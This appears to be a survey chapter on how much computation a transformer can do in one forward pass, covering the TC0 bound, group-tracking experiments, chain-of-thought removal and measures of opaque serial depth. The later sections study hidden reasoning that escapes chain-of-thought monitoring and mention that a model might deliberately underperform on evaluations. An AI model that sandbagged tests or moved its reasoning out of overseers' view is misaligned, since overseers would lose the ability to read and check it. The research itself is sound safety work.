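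Recurrence helps so little because the query comes last in the prompt. A recurrent layer processes the tables before the query specifies which entries are needed, and its state is too small to store them all. A list of A5 moves avoids this problem because the model can apply each move as it arrives and then discard it. Recurrent layers can therefore help a model track state, but they don't replace attention for lookups.

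Ye and colleagues suggest that their theorem explains why hybrids gain little on deep reasoning problems, but they caution that the task is theoretical and that its practical implications need testing. The size condition supports their caution, because for L = 2 the exponent is 1/1,024, and a model with an Hdp of 65,536 would need a prompt of about 10^4,932 tokens before the theorem applied. The theorem shows that the two kinds of layer differ in principle, but it cannot explain how any hybrid in use performs.

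## Training experiments on small transformers

A construction proves that suitable weights exist, but training may never find them. Researchers therefore train small transformers from random weights on tasks such as the A5 word problem to see what they learn. These tasks are convenient because a program can generate any number of examples of any length and label every position correctly.

### Layers against width

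Merrill and Sabharwal trained models on 100 million lists of A5 elements. At each position, the model had to output the product of the elements so far, without generating intermediate tokens. One series had a width of 512 and between 6 and 24 layers, in steps of three. The other had 6 layers and a width of 128, 256, 512 or 1,024.

Training on long lists from the start didn't work. Merrill and Sabharwal suspect that while a model still gets the early positions wrong, the later ones contribute mostly noise. They therefore began with lists of two elements and kept doubling the length. For each model, they recorded the last position n at which accuracy was at least 95%, and they kept only the best run for each size. With d for the number of layers and w for the width, they fitted two lines:

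d = 4.8·log2 n − 15.8

n = 7.2·log2 w − 41.7

Both fits are close, with r² values of 0.93 and 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit. Handling a list twice as long takes 4.8 more layers, while doubling the width lets the model handle only 7.2 more elements.

For a list of 100 elements, log2 n is about 6.64, so a model of width 512 needs about 16 layers (4.8 × 6.64 − 15.8). A 6-layer model would need a width of about 840,000 to reach the same length, since log2 w would have to be (100 + 41.7)/7.2, or about 19.7.

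The width estimate is much less reliable than the layer estimate. It extrapolates from only four widths to one 820 times the largest tested. Over those four widths, the fitted line runs from 9 to 30 elements. The exponential curve must also overestimate the width that very long lists require, because two rounds of table lookups need less width. Training might not find such tables, however.

A comparison within the tested range is safer. The number of weights in the layers is roughly proportional to d·w², so quadrupling the depth adds about as many weights as doubling the width.

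| Layers | Width | Weights, relative to the first row | Elements tracked, by the fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 512 | 1 | 23 |
| 6 | 1,024 | 4 | 30 |
| 24 | 512 | 4 | 313 |

With the same number of weights, the deep model thus tracks about ten times as many elements as the wide one.

The slope of 4.8 layers per doubling is close to the slope of Merrill and Sabharwal's construction for regular languages, which needs 4 layers per doubling if every layer has its own weights and 8 if the layers repeat. They conclude that the trained models use slightly more layers than necessary, but that comparison ignores the constants in the formulas. For 100 elements, the construction with separate weights needs 33 layers, twice as many as the fitted line gives. The two would meet only at about 67 million elements, so the trained models used fewer layers than the construction within the tested range. One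 possible reason is that a layer can combine more than two elements at once. The line cannot hold for short lists, because it gives zero layers for a list of ten elements.

Merrill and Sabharwal's main text mentions lists of up to 1,024 elements. According to their appendix, however, training stopped at 128 elements for all the width runs and some of the depth runs, and at 512 for the other depth runs. They added the runs with longer lists because the first 24-layer models solved lists of 128 elements.

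### How many elements one pass can track

*Ceiling of a Task* reports similar experiments with models of 2, 4 and 8 layers, again with a width of 512 and the running product as the label at every position. It measures the tracked prefix, the longest initial part of a list in which the model is at least 90% accurate at every position.

| Layers | Tracked prefix | Layers needed for this length, by Merrill and Sabharwal's line |
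|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 8 | None |
| 4 | About 30 | 8 |
| 8 | About 110 | 17 |

In two-layer and four-layer models, the length of the tracked prefix did not change much with the length of the list. On lists of 64 elements, four-layer models no longer got the final product right, while eight-layer models got it right 88.6% of the time.

The four-layer and eight-layer models had only half as many layers as the fitted line predicts they would need. The accuracy threshold was slightly lower, but that alone is unlikely to explain a twofold difference. The coefficients 4.8 and −15.8 therefore describe one training setup, not transformers in general.

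Even the shape of the relation between depth and the length of the tracked prefix is uncertain. If the prefix grew exponentially with the number of layers, the increase from 8 to 30 elements between two and four layers would imply about 420 elements at eight layers. The measured values are closer to 2L², which gives 8, 32 and 128 elements for L = 2, 4 and 8 layers. However, the longest lists in this comparison had 128 elements, so the eight-layer models had little room to do better, and three depths are too few to decide between the two shapes.

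A model with eight layers that tracks 110 elements cannot be applying them one per layer. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu et al., 2023) introduced the term "shortcut" for solutions that use fewer layers than there are elements. According to Merrill and Sabharwal, the paper also gave an earlier construction for tracking any finite automaton in about log n layers. The construction needed different weights for each input length and left out the step in which each layer adds its result to the existing vector, so it was unclear whether a standard transformer could implement it. The A5 experiments show that training can find some shortcut in standard transformers, but accuracy alone does not show whether the models combine neighbouring elements in pairs or do something else.

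### Training with a chain of thought

In 2024, Li and colleagues compared three ways of training a model on each of four tasks: addition modulo 7, the composition of permutations from S5, repeated squaring modulo a prime, and circuit evaluation. The model either learned from the final answer alone, received the intermediate results as additional labels, or wrote them down as a chain of thought.

On the last three tasks, models with a chain always did better than the others, and the gap was largest for models with few layers. On addition modulo 7, models with few layers also did well without a chain if they had the additional labels and the lists were not too long. To save computation, Li and colleagues gave each model the correct chain instead of letting it generate its own, and counted an example as solved only if the model predicted every token in the chain. This slightly understates the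 models' accuracy, since a chain with an error can still end in the right answer.

*Ceiling of a Task* adds the reverse test, in which a model is trained with a chain that is then removed. Four-layer models solved all A5 lists of 8 to 128 elements when they wrote the running product after every element. Replacing the finished chain with filler tokens, random tokens or a fixed template reduced accuracy to between 1.5% and 1.9%, close to the 1.7% (1/60) expected from guessing.

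Reinforcement learning did not change this. The models first trained on correct chains for lists of 32 elements, but only for 3,000 steps, so they still made many mistakes. They then trained for another 1,500 steps with a reward that depended only on the final answer. Under three different algorithms, accuracy ended between 71% and 80% with the chain and between 1.4% and 1.9% without it. An earlier experiment had started from models that were already perfect. Every answer then received the same reward, so the algorithm had nothing to reinforce and the models did not change.

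These results agree with the theorem that a model without its chain cannot exceed the task's ceiling, but they are weak evidence for it, because accuracy also fell to chance on tasks that a single pass can solve. One was the group Z60, the 60 positions of a minute hand, where a single pass can find the answer by counting. On A5, accuracy fell to chance even for lists of 8 elements, although four-layer models without a chain can learn to track about 30. A model that has always had a chain apparently never learns to compute the answer directly, even when a single pass could do so.

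### Solutions that training does not find

The group A4 × Z5 is the clearest example of how a model may fail to learn something it could compute. Like A5 and Z60, it has 60 elements. Each element combines one of the 12 even rearrangements of four objects with one of five positions on a dial. The group is solvable, so TC0 circuits can multiply lists of its elements of any length.

The rearrangements of the four objects behave like the robot on a grid, whose steps depended on its earlier turns. Each rearrangement combines one of three turns with one of four shifts. The turns add up, but the effect of a shift depends on the turns before it. A circuit can count the turns before each rearrangement, use that count to express every shift relative to fixed directions, and then count the shifts.

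Models trained without a chain learned the part of the answer that depends only on counts, but not the second round of counting. On lists of 64 and 128 elements, they got the total turn and the position of the dial right at least 99.9% of the time. Those two values narrow the product to four of the 60 elements, and the models got the product right 25% of the time, the rate expected from guessing among four.

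The missing round isn't hard on its own. Once all the shifts are in fixed directions, the result depends only on whether the number of each kind is even or odd. That is a parity problem, and four-layer models learned parity in the same study. They also learned to count turns, so the difficulty seems to be discovering two steps when the second is useful only after the first.

Parity is an example of this gap. When trained with the running parity as a label at every position, 15 of 18 four-layer models without a chain of thought reached at least 99.7% accuracy, and the other three stayed at 50%. When the final answer was the only label, models reached 66% on 8 bits and 50% on longer strings. The architecture was the same in both cases, so it cannot explain the failure. The extra labels turn one hard problem into a series of easier ones, since the answer for the first two bits helps with the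 third. Three models failed even with these labels, so a single unsuccessful run would have been misleading.

The same thing happens in the S5 problem, where a parity count determines whether the product is an even or an odd permutation, which doubles the chance of guessing the product correctly.

| Elements in the list | Models that learned this shortcut |
|---|---|
| 16 | 2 of 3 |
| 32 | 6 of 8 |
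| 64 | 5 of 8 |
| 128 | 8 of 8 |
| 256 | 0 of 3 |

These models had labels at every position. Models trained with only the final answer as a label did not learn the shortcut on lists of 16 to 64 elements, even after 120,000 steps, at least twelve times the usual number.

The theory doesn't support reading two further failures as signs of a limit on sequential computation. In the first, some of the models that wrote a chain wrote only every second, fourth or eighth running product, or fewer, and all of these stayed at chance. *Ceiling of a Task* concludes that a chain helps only if its length grows with the input. But a chain with every second product also grows with the input, and each of its steps requires multiplying just two more elements. A single pass with four layers can track about 30 elements, so the models could have used the shorter chain but did not learn to.

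The other is repeated squaring in Li and colleagues' experiments. The input gives a prime p below 1,000, a starting number r and some number of squaring signs. Cryptographers believe that no parallel method is much faster than squaring step by step when the remainders are taken modulo the product of two large secret primes. With a single small prime there is a shortcut, because the results soon repeat. With p = 7 and r = 3, the successive remainders are

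3, 2, 4, 2, 4, 2, …

After the first squaring, the answer depends only on whether the number of squarings is odd or even. A circuit can count the squaring signs and look up the answer in a table for each of the fewer than 170,000 pairs of p and r, so the problem is in TC0 however many signs the input has. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their version does not exactly meet the conditions of the hardness assumption. Models without a chain of thought still did poorly on it, but the TC0 bound cannot be the reason.

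### Telling a limit of depth from a failure to learn

Training failed on A4 × Z5 even with labels at every position and fresh examples at every step, so a failure in training does not show that a problem lies outside TC0. Someone unfamiliar with solvable groups could wrongly conclude from the 25% accuracy that no shallow solution exists. Mathematicians know a constant-depth method for A4 × Z5 but not for A5, and they know it from algebra, since these experiments could not have revealed it.

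As a control, *Ceiling of a Task* trained the same models on Z60, which has as many elements as A5 and so the same vocabulary and the same chance of guessing right. Without a chain, the models solved Z60 completely on lists of 128 elements, so neither the length of the lists nor the number of possible answers caused their failure on A5. At 256 elements, accuracy dropped even on the commutative groups, which indicated that the training had been too short, so the main comparison leaves out lists of that length.

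Varying the depth is a further check, because adding layers should make little difference if a model fails from having too few examples or poor labels. On A5, the length at which models failed rose steeply with the number of layers in both studies, and width made much less difference. This is good evidence that depth limited these models, although the same depth might have been enough with better training.

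By contrast, Lyu and colleagues found that deeper image encoders were no better at representing series of rotations in three dimensions, and took this as support for the TC0 bound. But linear modules trained on top of the encoders carried out the rotations one after another, so the encoder's depth was largely unrelated to the length of the series.

The bound concerns lists of unlimited length, so no experiment of this kind can confirm or refute it. A failure on 128 elements is not evidence about TC0, since Merrill and Sabharwal's construction solves lists of that length with 33 layers. The successes are not evidence that the A5 problem is in TC0 either, because at every depth accuracy fell beyond some length.

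Some training methods are too weak to test the theory. In *Ceiling of a Task*, models that saw only the final answer in training, with or without filler tokens in place of a chain of thought, stayed at chance on all four groups, even on Z60 with inputs of just 8 elements. The paper notes that these runs neither support nor test its theorems. They are therefore not evidence that filler tokens fail to replace a chain of thought, although the theory predicts this for A5.

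### Learning which points a graph connects

Roy and Saparov (2025), in *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*, trained four-layer models on directed graphs of 50 to 800 points. Each model had to learn one fixed graph. Given two tokens, a starting point and a goal, it had to answer whether a path leads from the first to the second. It was trained on some pairs with their answers and had to infer the answers for other pairs.

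The models learned well when the graph was a grid whose links all point toward increasing coordinates. In such a grid, a path from u to v exists exactly when no coordinate of v is smaller than the same coordinate of u. A model that learns each point's coordinates can therefore tell whether a path exists by comparing them. Grids with more dimensions were harder, and larger models did better. The models struggled on graphs made of many separate chains, and increasing model size helped much less. Larger graphs with the same number of chains were easier to learn.

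Roy and Saparov explain the difference by saying that separate chains do not fit as easily into a space with few dimensions. They point out that one coordinate is not enough for the chains A→B→C and D→E→F. But two coordinates are:

| Point | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Second coordinate | 0 | 1 | 2 | −3 | −2 | −1 |

Both coordinates increase along a chain, but between the chains one increases and the other decreases, so the comparison correctly finds no path. The same method works for any number of chains of any length, if the gaps between them are large enough. By Roy and Saparov's definition, these graphs therefore have the same dimension as the flat grids that the models learned easily, so a simple solution exists, although training has trouble finding it.

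The TC0 bound has no bearing on these results, because the input always has two tokens and a finite table can cover all 640,000 ordered pairs of points in an 800-point graph. The bound would matter if the graph were part of the input and could grow.

### Learning to search a graph

*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) proves that, in one restricted case, training finds weights that let a transformer search a graph. The prompt lists a directed graph's links, a goal and a starting point. The model then writes the points it visits in a depth-first search, moving to an unvisited point whenever a link leads to one and otherwise going back to the point from which it first reached its current one.

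Their transformer has two layers. The first copies the preceding token into each position, so that the position for the end of a link also holds the link's start. The second has two heads. One gives a high score to every point the current point links to, and cancels the score if the trace already contains that point. The other gives a lower score to the point the search came from, so the model goes back only when the current point has no links to new points.

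Ma and Sojoudi prove that for a single-layer transformer to do this search, the product of its number of heads, width and precision must grow at least in proportion to N², where N is the number of points in the graph. With two layers, growth in proportion to N log N is enough. The proof for a single layer resembles the one for the question about Einstein's birthplace, because a single layer cannot first connect each link's start with its end and then look up the link it needs.

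For the proof about training, Ma and Sojoudi fix the first layer and train only the part of the second that determines the attention scores. The training data consist of correct search traces on a single graph, with its points relabelled in every possible way. Under idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, they prove that the model's error on every graph with N points and every valid trace falls towards zero. After training for a time t, the error is at most a constant times

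t^(−(N−1)/N).

The exponent is close to −1 for large N, so ten times as much training reduces this limit almost tenfold. The score for moving forward grows twice as fast as the score for going back, so the model learns to prefer new points.

They tested the theory with N = 16 on 64,325 search situations from 300 random graphs that the model had not seen. The measured exponents agreed with the theory. In most situations, the model chose a correct move from t = 40 on, but it took until about t = 20,000 when the current point also had a link back to the point the search had come from. In that case, both heads add to the earlier point's score, so the model needs much longer to learn to prefer an unvisited point.

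The result depends on having the first layer already in place and starting the trained weights with small, carefully chosen differences. If the weights all start out equal, the head for going back may never become active. The test graphs also had the same number of points as the training graph, so the experiment does not show that the model can search larger graphs.

The task is also easier for a single pass than deciding whether a path exists, because the trace carries the sequential part of the search and each pass only has to choose the next move. Ma and Sojoudi show that extra layers can move some of this work back into the pass. With k layers, where k is at least 3, a transformer without a mask can check before each move whether the goal lies within 2^(k−3) links of a candidate point, or 128 links at ten layers. They set the weights for this construction by hand, and their proof about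 training covers only the two-layer model.

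## Measurements on released language models

Released language models have many more layers than the small transformers in the training experiments, and they learned mostly from ordinary text, not from lists of group elements. Experimenters test what such a model can do in one pass by asking it to answer immediately, or by letting it reason and then overwriting its chain of thought before it answers. The answer may take a few tokens, so "one pass" here can mean a few passes.

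### Rotations described in words

*Ceiling of a Task* tested four Qwen3 models, open-weight reasoning models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, on the A5 problem. The prompt names 60 orientations of an object, such as Upright-North, and lists the rotations to apply in order. For each rotation, it also gives the resulting orientation for every starting orientation, so the model needs no group theory. The model must name the final orientation.

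The models could think for at most 2,048 tokens. The experimenters then forced an answer, either with the chain of thought in place or after replacing it with the same number of copies of a neutral filler token. They ran the same test on Z60 and A4 × Z5, two solvable groups with 60 elements. Each entry below shows Qwen3-32B's accuracy on 200 problems, first with its chain of thought and then with filler.

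| Rotations | A5 | Z60 | A4 × Z5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 62% / 1% | 60% / 1% | 65% / 3% |
| 6 | 37% / 2% | 32% / 1% | 45% / 3% |
| 8 | 29% / 1% | 14% / 1% | 24% / 1% |
| 16 | 4% / 2% | 1% / 1% | 4% / 3% |

Without a chain of thought, no model got more than 3% right on A5 at any length. That is 6 out of 200, and guessing would get 3 or 4 right on average. Accuracy barely rose until the models could write at least 512 tokens.

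*Ceiling of a Task* presents the drop to chance accuracy on A5 as consistent with its Necessity theorem, which limits a model without its chain of thought to the accuracy of shallow circuits. But that limit equals chance, 1/60, only for long lists. Composing four rotations takes at most four table lookups in a row, and four-layer models trained from scratch can track about 30 elements of A5 in a single pass. So a shallow solution exists for lists of length 4, but the Qwen3 models did not use one.

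The control groups support this reading. TC0 circuits can multiply lists of any length in Z60 and A4 × Z5, yet the models did no better on them than on A5. The researchers had expected almost no loss on these two groups and acknowledge that they were wrong. They conclude that the models work through the rotations one by one in all three groups and never use the shortcuts available in Z60 and A4 × Z5. The shortcuts are also hard to find from the prompt, which uses the same names for the orientations in all three groups. To solve Z60 by counting, a model would first have to infer from the tables that the rotations add up like minutes on a clock.

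An even simpler control used a coin that someone flips or leaves alone at each step. Four steps allow only 16 possible inputs, yet Qwen3-14B scored 99% with its chain and 46% with filler. When counting marked items in a text, Qwen3-32B with filler scored 97% on the shortest texts and 17% on the longest. With the chain, it scored 97% or more. Constant depth cannot explain failures on such small inputs or on counting.

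The bound also does not explain why accuracy fell with length when the models kept their chains of thought. Accuracy fell just as steeply on Z60, and 2,048 tokens allow 128 for each of 16 rotations, far more than needed to write down the current orientation. The models may have misread the tables or used their tokens on something else.

### Mathematics problems without a chain

*Ceiling of a Task* also tested models on mathematics problems from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, and AIME, an American school competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. The models were Qwen3-32B and three smaller models, with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, that the company DeepSeek had trained on the output of its reasoning model R1. They could write up to 8,192 or 16,384 tokens, depending on their size.

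Replacing the chain with filler lowered the four models' accuracy on MATH-500 by 52 to 60 percentage points. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 82 points on the 2024 AIME and 69 on the 2025 AIME. With filler, the models scored between 13% and 33% on MATH-500, and the largest model scored highest. Larger models thus solved more problems without a chain, but the chain raised their accuracy by about as much as it did for smaller ones.

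Another test kept only the beginning of the chain of thought. Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose in step with how often the correct answer already appeared in that part.

| Part of the chain kept | Accuracy | Chains in which this part contains the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 13.3% | 15.8% |
| 50% | 33.3% | 38.3% |
| 75% | 60.0% | 68.3% |

The model could therefore rarely finish a half-done solution in one pass. The values in the last column may be slightly too high, because a short number can appear in a chain by chance.

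Shuffling the sentences of the chain changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, because the sentence that states the answer stays intact. Shuffling the tokens reduced Qwen3-32B's accuracy on AIME to zero, although the answer still appeared in 33% to 45% of the shuffled chains across the tests. *Ceiling of a Task* attributes this drop to the serial work of putting the tokens back in order. This is doubtful because sorting is in TC0, and because a reader can no longer tell which of the many numbers in a shuffled text was the conclusion. According to the paper's appendix, a drop in accuracy after a shuffle also provides no information about the chain.

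The models still depended on their chains after reinforcement learning. The researchers evaluated 22 Qwen3 checkpoints saved during training runs, most of which rewarded either correct answers or, as a control, random ones. They excluded three checkpoints whose forced answers did not depend on the chain at all. The other 19 scored 56% to 95% on MATH-500 with their chains and 19% to 33% with filler instead.

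Nobody knows the best accuracy shallow circuits could reach on these problems, so the drops in accuracy don't show that one pass is too shallow for them. Training taught the models to reason before answering and did little to reward answering immediately. In the training experiments, small models always trained with a chain of thought also fell to chance without one, even on lists short enough for one pass.

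### Measuring single-pass ability over time

Researchers often track progress by estimating a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *Think Fast* (2026), by Gould and colleagues, estimates this horizon for frontier models that answer without a chain of thought. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, considers such measurements valuable but hard to interpret, because a model told to answer immediately may not use its full ability to find the correct answer.

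Fine-tuning a model on similar problems would address this, but it might also teach the model new skills, so the result would overstate its earlier ability. With too little preparation, the result would understate it, and a model might also underperform deliberately. A rise in measured single-pass ability over the years could therefore come from deeper networks, better use of the same depth, or a greater tendency to answer without reasoning.

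### Combining two facts

Questions that combine two facts test a much shorter computation. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports results for models that its researchers pretrained, with up to 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of text. A prompt gives the birth years of three people, says that each of three others was born in the same year as one of the first three, and asks when one of those others was born. The model has to find which of the first three people shares that person's birth year and then look up the year.

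Guessing among the three years succeeds 33.3% of the time. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did better, at about 50%. A model would get that score if it could answer a quarter of the questions and guessed the rest. Most of this advantage disappeared when the researchers added 500 tokens of unrelated text. Linear models and hybrids also failed to answer reliably, and different wordings did not help.

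In theory, a few layers are enough for two lookups, so these models had far more depth than the task requires. Other models have managed two steps under different conditions. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) gave Gemma-2-27B lists of paired words without stating the connection. One list might pair Banff with Ottawa and Yellowstone with Washington, so the model has to go from a park to its country and then to the capital. With 20 examples in the prompt, the model reached high accuracy, and its hidden vectors suggested that it identified the unstated link before the answer.

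The two results don't contradict each other, because these puzzles use facts the model learned in training, while the birth-year questions use facts that appear only in the prompt. Gemma-2-27B is also larger and was given many examples of the pattern.

Models can also fail to combine facts they know. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises earlier work in which models answered two questions correctly on their own but failed on the question that combined them. Press and colleagues named this difference the compositionality gap in 2023. Later studies found that the size of these failures varies between subjects and settings, and that a model often retrieves the intermediate fact correctly but its higher layers don't use it.

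One possible cause is that each layer has its own weights. Suppose a model stores the capital of Canada in its lower layers but identifies Canada only in a higher layer. No later layer can then supply the capital. If the model wrote "Canada" as a token, the lower layers could process it and retrieve the capital. Repeating the same layers would also help. This would be a limitation of a fixed stack of layers, but it would arise after only two steps and be unrelated to TC0.

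### Filler tokens and repeated prompts

Filler tokens add positions to a pass but hardly any depth. According to *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), early tests on two commercial models, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, found that they did equally well on common question-answering and mathematics benchmarks whether they used filler tokens or answered immediately. The paper cautions that this might change with larger models.

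None of the Qwen3 checkpoints in *Ceiling of a Task* had learned to use the extra positions that filler provides. They did no better with a chain of filler than with an empty chain, and nearly all did slightly worse. The checkpoint based on Qwen3-14B, for example, solved 31.6% of the MATH-500 problems with filler, 33.4% with the question repeated to the length of the original chain, and 34.0% with an empty chain.

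Repeating the whole prompt once has given better results. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) tested this on several benchmarks with models from the Gemini, GPT, Claude and DeepSeek families. When the models were told not to reason, repetition improved accuracy in 47 of 70 tests and never reduced it. The answers did not get longer or take more time. With reasoning enabled, repetition made little or no difference, perhaps because reasoning models often learn to repeat parts of the question themselves.

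The likely reason is that the mask stops tokens from attending to later ones, so when a question follows a long list of facts, the model can't use the question to pick out the relevant facts as it processes them. In a repeated prompt, every token of the second copy can attend to the whole first copy, including the question. Chen and colleagues' lookup task is difficult because its tables also come before the query, and with a second copy a narrow decoder could use the doubling method.

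Sheffield and colleagues' formula implies that doubling the length of the input adds only one sequential step per layer, so repetition helps a model use the depth it already has. The gains show that these models could do more in one pass than the original prompts showed, so a poor result with a single prompt is weak evidence of a limit.

### Opaque serial depth

Another approach is to calculate how long a computation an architecture allows between readable outputs, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues call its opaque serial depth. Their circuits can contain two kinds of gate. One combines two numbers by an associative operation, such as addition, multiplication or taking the larger number. The other applies a smooth or piecewise smooth function to a single number.

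For a network that computes a function f with S parameters, they define

Depth(f) = min over C of the length of the longest path in C,

where C can be any circuit that computes f and whose size is polynomial in S. To apply this to a language model, someone must decide which points in the computation count as interpretable. These are usually the input and output tokens. The opaque serial depth is the greatest depth of any part of the computation that starts at interpretable points and ends at the next one.

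A transformer that reasons in readable text has the opaque serial depth of a single pass at its maximum input length, no matter how many tokens it writes. If the text became unreadable, the model's opaque serial depth would also grow with the number of tokens.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a network of one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Adding four numbers in a tree takes two steps.

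| Part of the network | Multiply | Add | Set negatives to zero | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The sum is 9. This is an upper bound because it comes from one particular circuit, and finding the shallowest circuit is generally intractable. The same method gives the following bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models, where T is the number of tokens.

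| Model | Bound for T tokens | At maximum length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8·log2 T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10·log2 T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16·log2 T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20·log2 T | 11,662 |

The largest model has 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. Input length has little effect because most attention layers in these models cover only a fixed window of recent tokens. In the smallest model, 4 of the 26 layers attend to the whole input.

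Brown-Cohen and colleagues also published a program that calculates such bounds in seconds, which can take hours by hand. Its bounds for Gemma 3 are 27% to 29% higher than those calculated by hand, because it misses some ways to shorten the circuit. For a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, the program gave a bound of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. The two models use a similar number of parameters per token, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that mixtures of experts probably have less depth. But the mixture-of-experts model in their example has only 28 layers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the experts. The example also uses a much shorter input, although by the formula above this explains little of the difference.

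### How depth grows in other architectures

Architecture can change opaque serial depth far more than the size of a transformer does. In this table, L is the number of layers, d the width, T the number of tokens and C the number of hidden reasoning steps. The table omits constant factors.

| Architecture | Upper bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Transformer that reasons in readable tokens | L·(log T + log d) |
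| Recurrent network | (L + T)·log d |
| Transformer that feeds hidden vectors back into itself | C·L·(log T + log d) |
| Text diffusion model with readable drafts | Depth of one revision |
| Model with an unreadable memory that persists between queries | No bound in terms of L, T and d |

A text diffusion model revises a whole draft repeatedly instead of writing one token after another. It counts as shallow here only if people can read every draft. Brown-Cohen and colleagues warn that even readable drafts might not explain how the model reached its answer, whereas a chain of thought often does.

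The formula for hidden vectors implies that a model whose depth is bounded at 4,490 per pass could reach a depth of about 4.5 million after 1,000 steps of hidden reasoning. No realistic increase in layers would add as much depth.

### A stricter rule for what counts as readable

Sheffield and colleagues at Redwood Research developed a variant called NLS depth, which defines interpretable points less subjectively. A point qualifies if the model learned in pretraining to produce text, code or other human-made material there, the tokens there keep the meanings they had in pretraining, and nobody has modified the model to use them as a different kind of data. Training also must not send gradients back through the tokens, as it could through hidden vectors.

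These rules let developers calculate the depth before they train a model. But a chain of thought still counts as interpretable even if reinforcement learning later makes it illegible, so low NLS depth doesn't guarantee that anyone can follow the model's reasoning.

The variant also allows more powerful gates. A gate can apply any function that turns two 32-bit values into one, and a circuit may contain up to 10^26 gates. Several operations then fit into one gate, and a 32-bit value can hold two of Gemma's 16-bit numbers. For Gemma 3 1B, a layer with a limited attention window has a depth of at most 73, a layer that attends to the whole input has 79, and choosing the output token takes 32 steps:

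22 × 73 + 4 × 79 + 32 = 1,954.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated a bound of 4,490 for the same model. Bounds can differ even when the model is the same, so they are comparable only if they were calculated with the same gates and similar effort to shorten the circuits.

By this measure, the depth of open models has grown roughly as the fourth root of the number of parameters they use per token. Redwood Research combines this with an estimate that training computation grows fivefold each year. If the parameters used per token grow as the square root of training computation, depth would grow by a factor of 5^(1/8), or about 1.22, per year and double every three to four years.

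### Why greater depth does not mean greater ability

An upper bound on depth limits the number of sequential steps a pass can contain, but a trained model does not necessarily use the steps available. A network with random weights has the same bound as a trained network of the same design, and the Qwen3 models failed on four coin flips even though their passes contain far more than four sequential steps.

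The count also treats all steps alike. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has an unusually high NLS depth because each of its 61 layers runs two procedures that repeatedly rescale a small table of 16 numbers. Each procedure adds about 100 steps, for a total of about 12,200. These calculations contain no learned parameters, so they cannot do any reasoning, and Redwood Research regards the high figure as a flaw in the definition. Without them, the longest remaining path is 25% shorter.

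Most steps in an ordinary transformer are similarly simple. Adding 4,096 products takes 12 steps of addition to produce one number in one vector. A bound of several thousand steps therefore does not mean that a model can work through an argument with several thousand steps.

The bound is more useful for comparing designs. A design change that multiplies depth by 1,000 allows hidden computations that no existing transformer could perform in one pass, even if the first models with that design don't learn to perform them.

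### Closed models

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the architectures of their strongest models, so the models' depths are unknown. No open model that reasons in text has an NLS depth above 17,000. Redwood Research hasn't measured the closed models but would be surprised if any had more than twice that depth.

Outsiders can establish little about how OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra works. Fortune (2026) describes a report by The Information that Astra uses recurrent depth, which means it repeats layers before producing a token. According to Fortune, this makes the model more efficient but moves part of its reasoning out of natural language. Raschka notes that The Information may have misunderstood the method or meant a different one. He adds that repeating layers doesn't suppress a visible chain of thought. A model that does more work before each token may need fewer tokens,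 but so might a larger model. Outsiders can study repeated layers directly in an open-weight model such as Nanbeige 4.2, but not in Astra.

In response to the reports, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the depth of Astra's computation graph is "within a factor of two of GPT-4", according to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* This would rule out thousands of steps of hidden reasoning. However, OpenAI has not published GPT-4's depth, and Pachocki's statement doesn't specify how he counts steps. Even a doubling would not be exceptional, because the two models are about three and a half years apart, and Redwood Research's estimate for ordinary transformers implies that depth doubles in about that time.

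If Astra repeats its layers at most a fixed number of times, each pass still lies within TC0. The bound would stop applying only if the number of repetitions could grow with input length, and the public statements don't settle whether it can. Redwood Research also points out that Astra's chain of thought is much less useful for monitoring than that of earlier OpenAI models. Greater depth or changes in training could have contributed to this.

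Tests of closed models have a related weakness. A user who asks for an immediate answer usually cannot inspect the whole computation, and must judge from the provider's settings, the reported token count and the response time whether the model did any hidden reasoning.

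## The cost of evaluating a reward and of choosing the best action

An agent that pursues a goal may need to compute several functions, and the TC0 bound can rule out computing one of them in a single forward pass without ruling out the others. Theorists study these functions with Markov decision processes (MDPs), which consist of states, actions, a rule that gives the next state, and a rule that gives the agent's reward. The agent acts for a fixed number of steps and tries to maximize its total reward.

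### Reward, transition, value and best action

*On Representation Complexity of Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Huang and Russell, 2023) begins with an MDP whose states are strings of n bits. Each action flips the bits at two positions, or changes nothing if the two positions are the same. The agent has n steps and receives a reward of 1 for each step that begins with all bits at 0.

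Four functions describe this problem:

- the reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s
- the transition P(s, a), which gives the next state
- the value V*(s), which is the total reward the agent collects from s if it acts as well as possible
- the best action π*(s), also called the optimal policy

With four bits and four steps to go, some of their values are:

| State | Reward | Best action | Next state | Value |
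|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 1 | (1, 1) | 0000 | 4 |
| 0110 | 0 | (2, 3) | 0000 | 3 |
| 1111 | 0 | (1, 2) | 0011 | 2 |
| 0111 | 0 | Any | Depends on the action | 0 |

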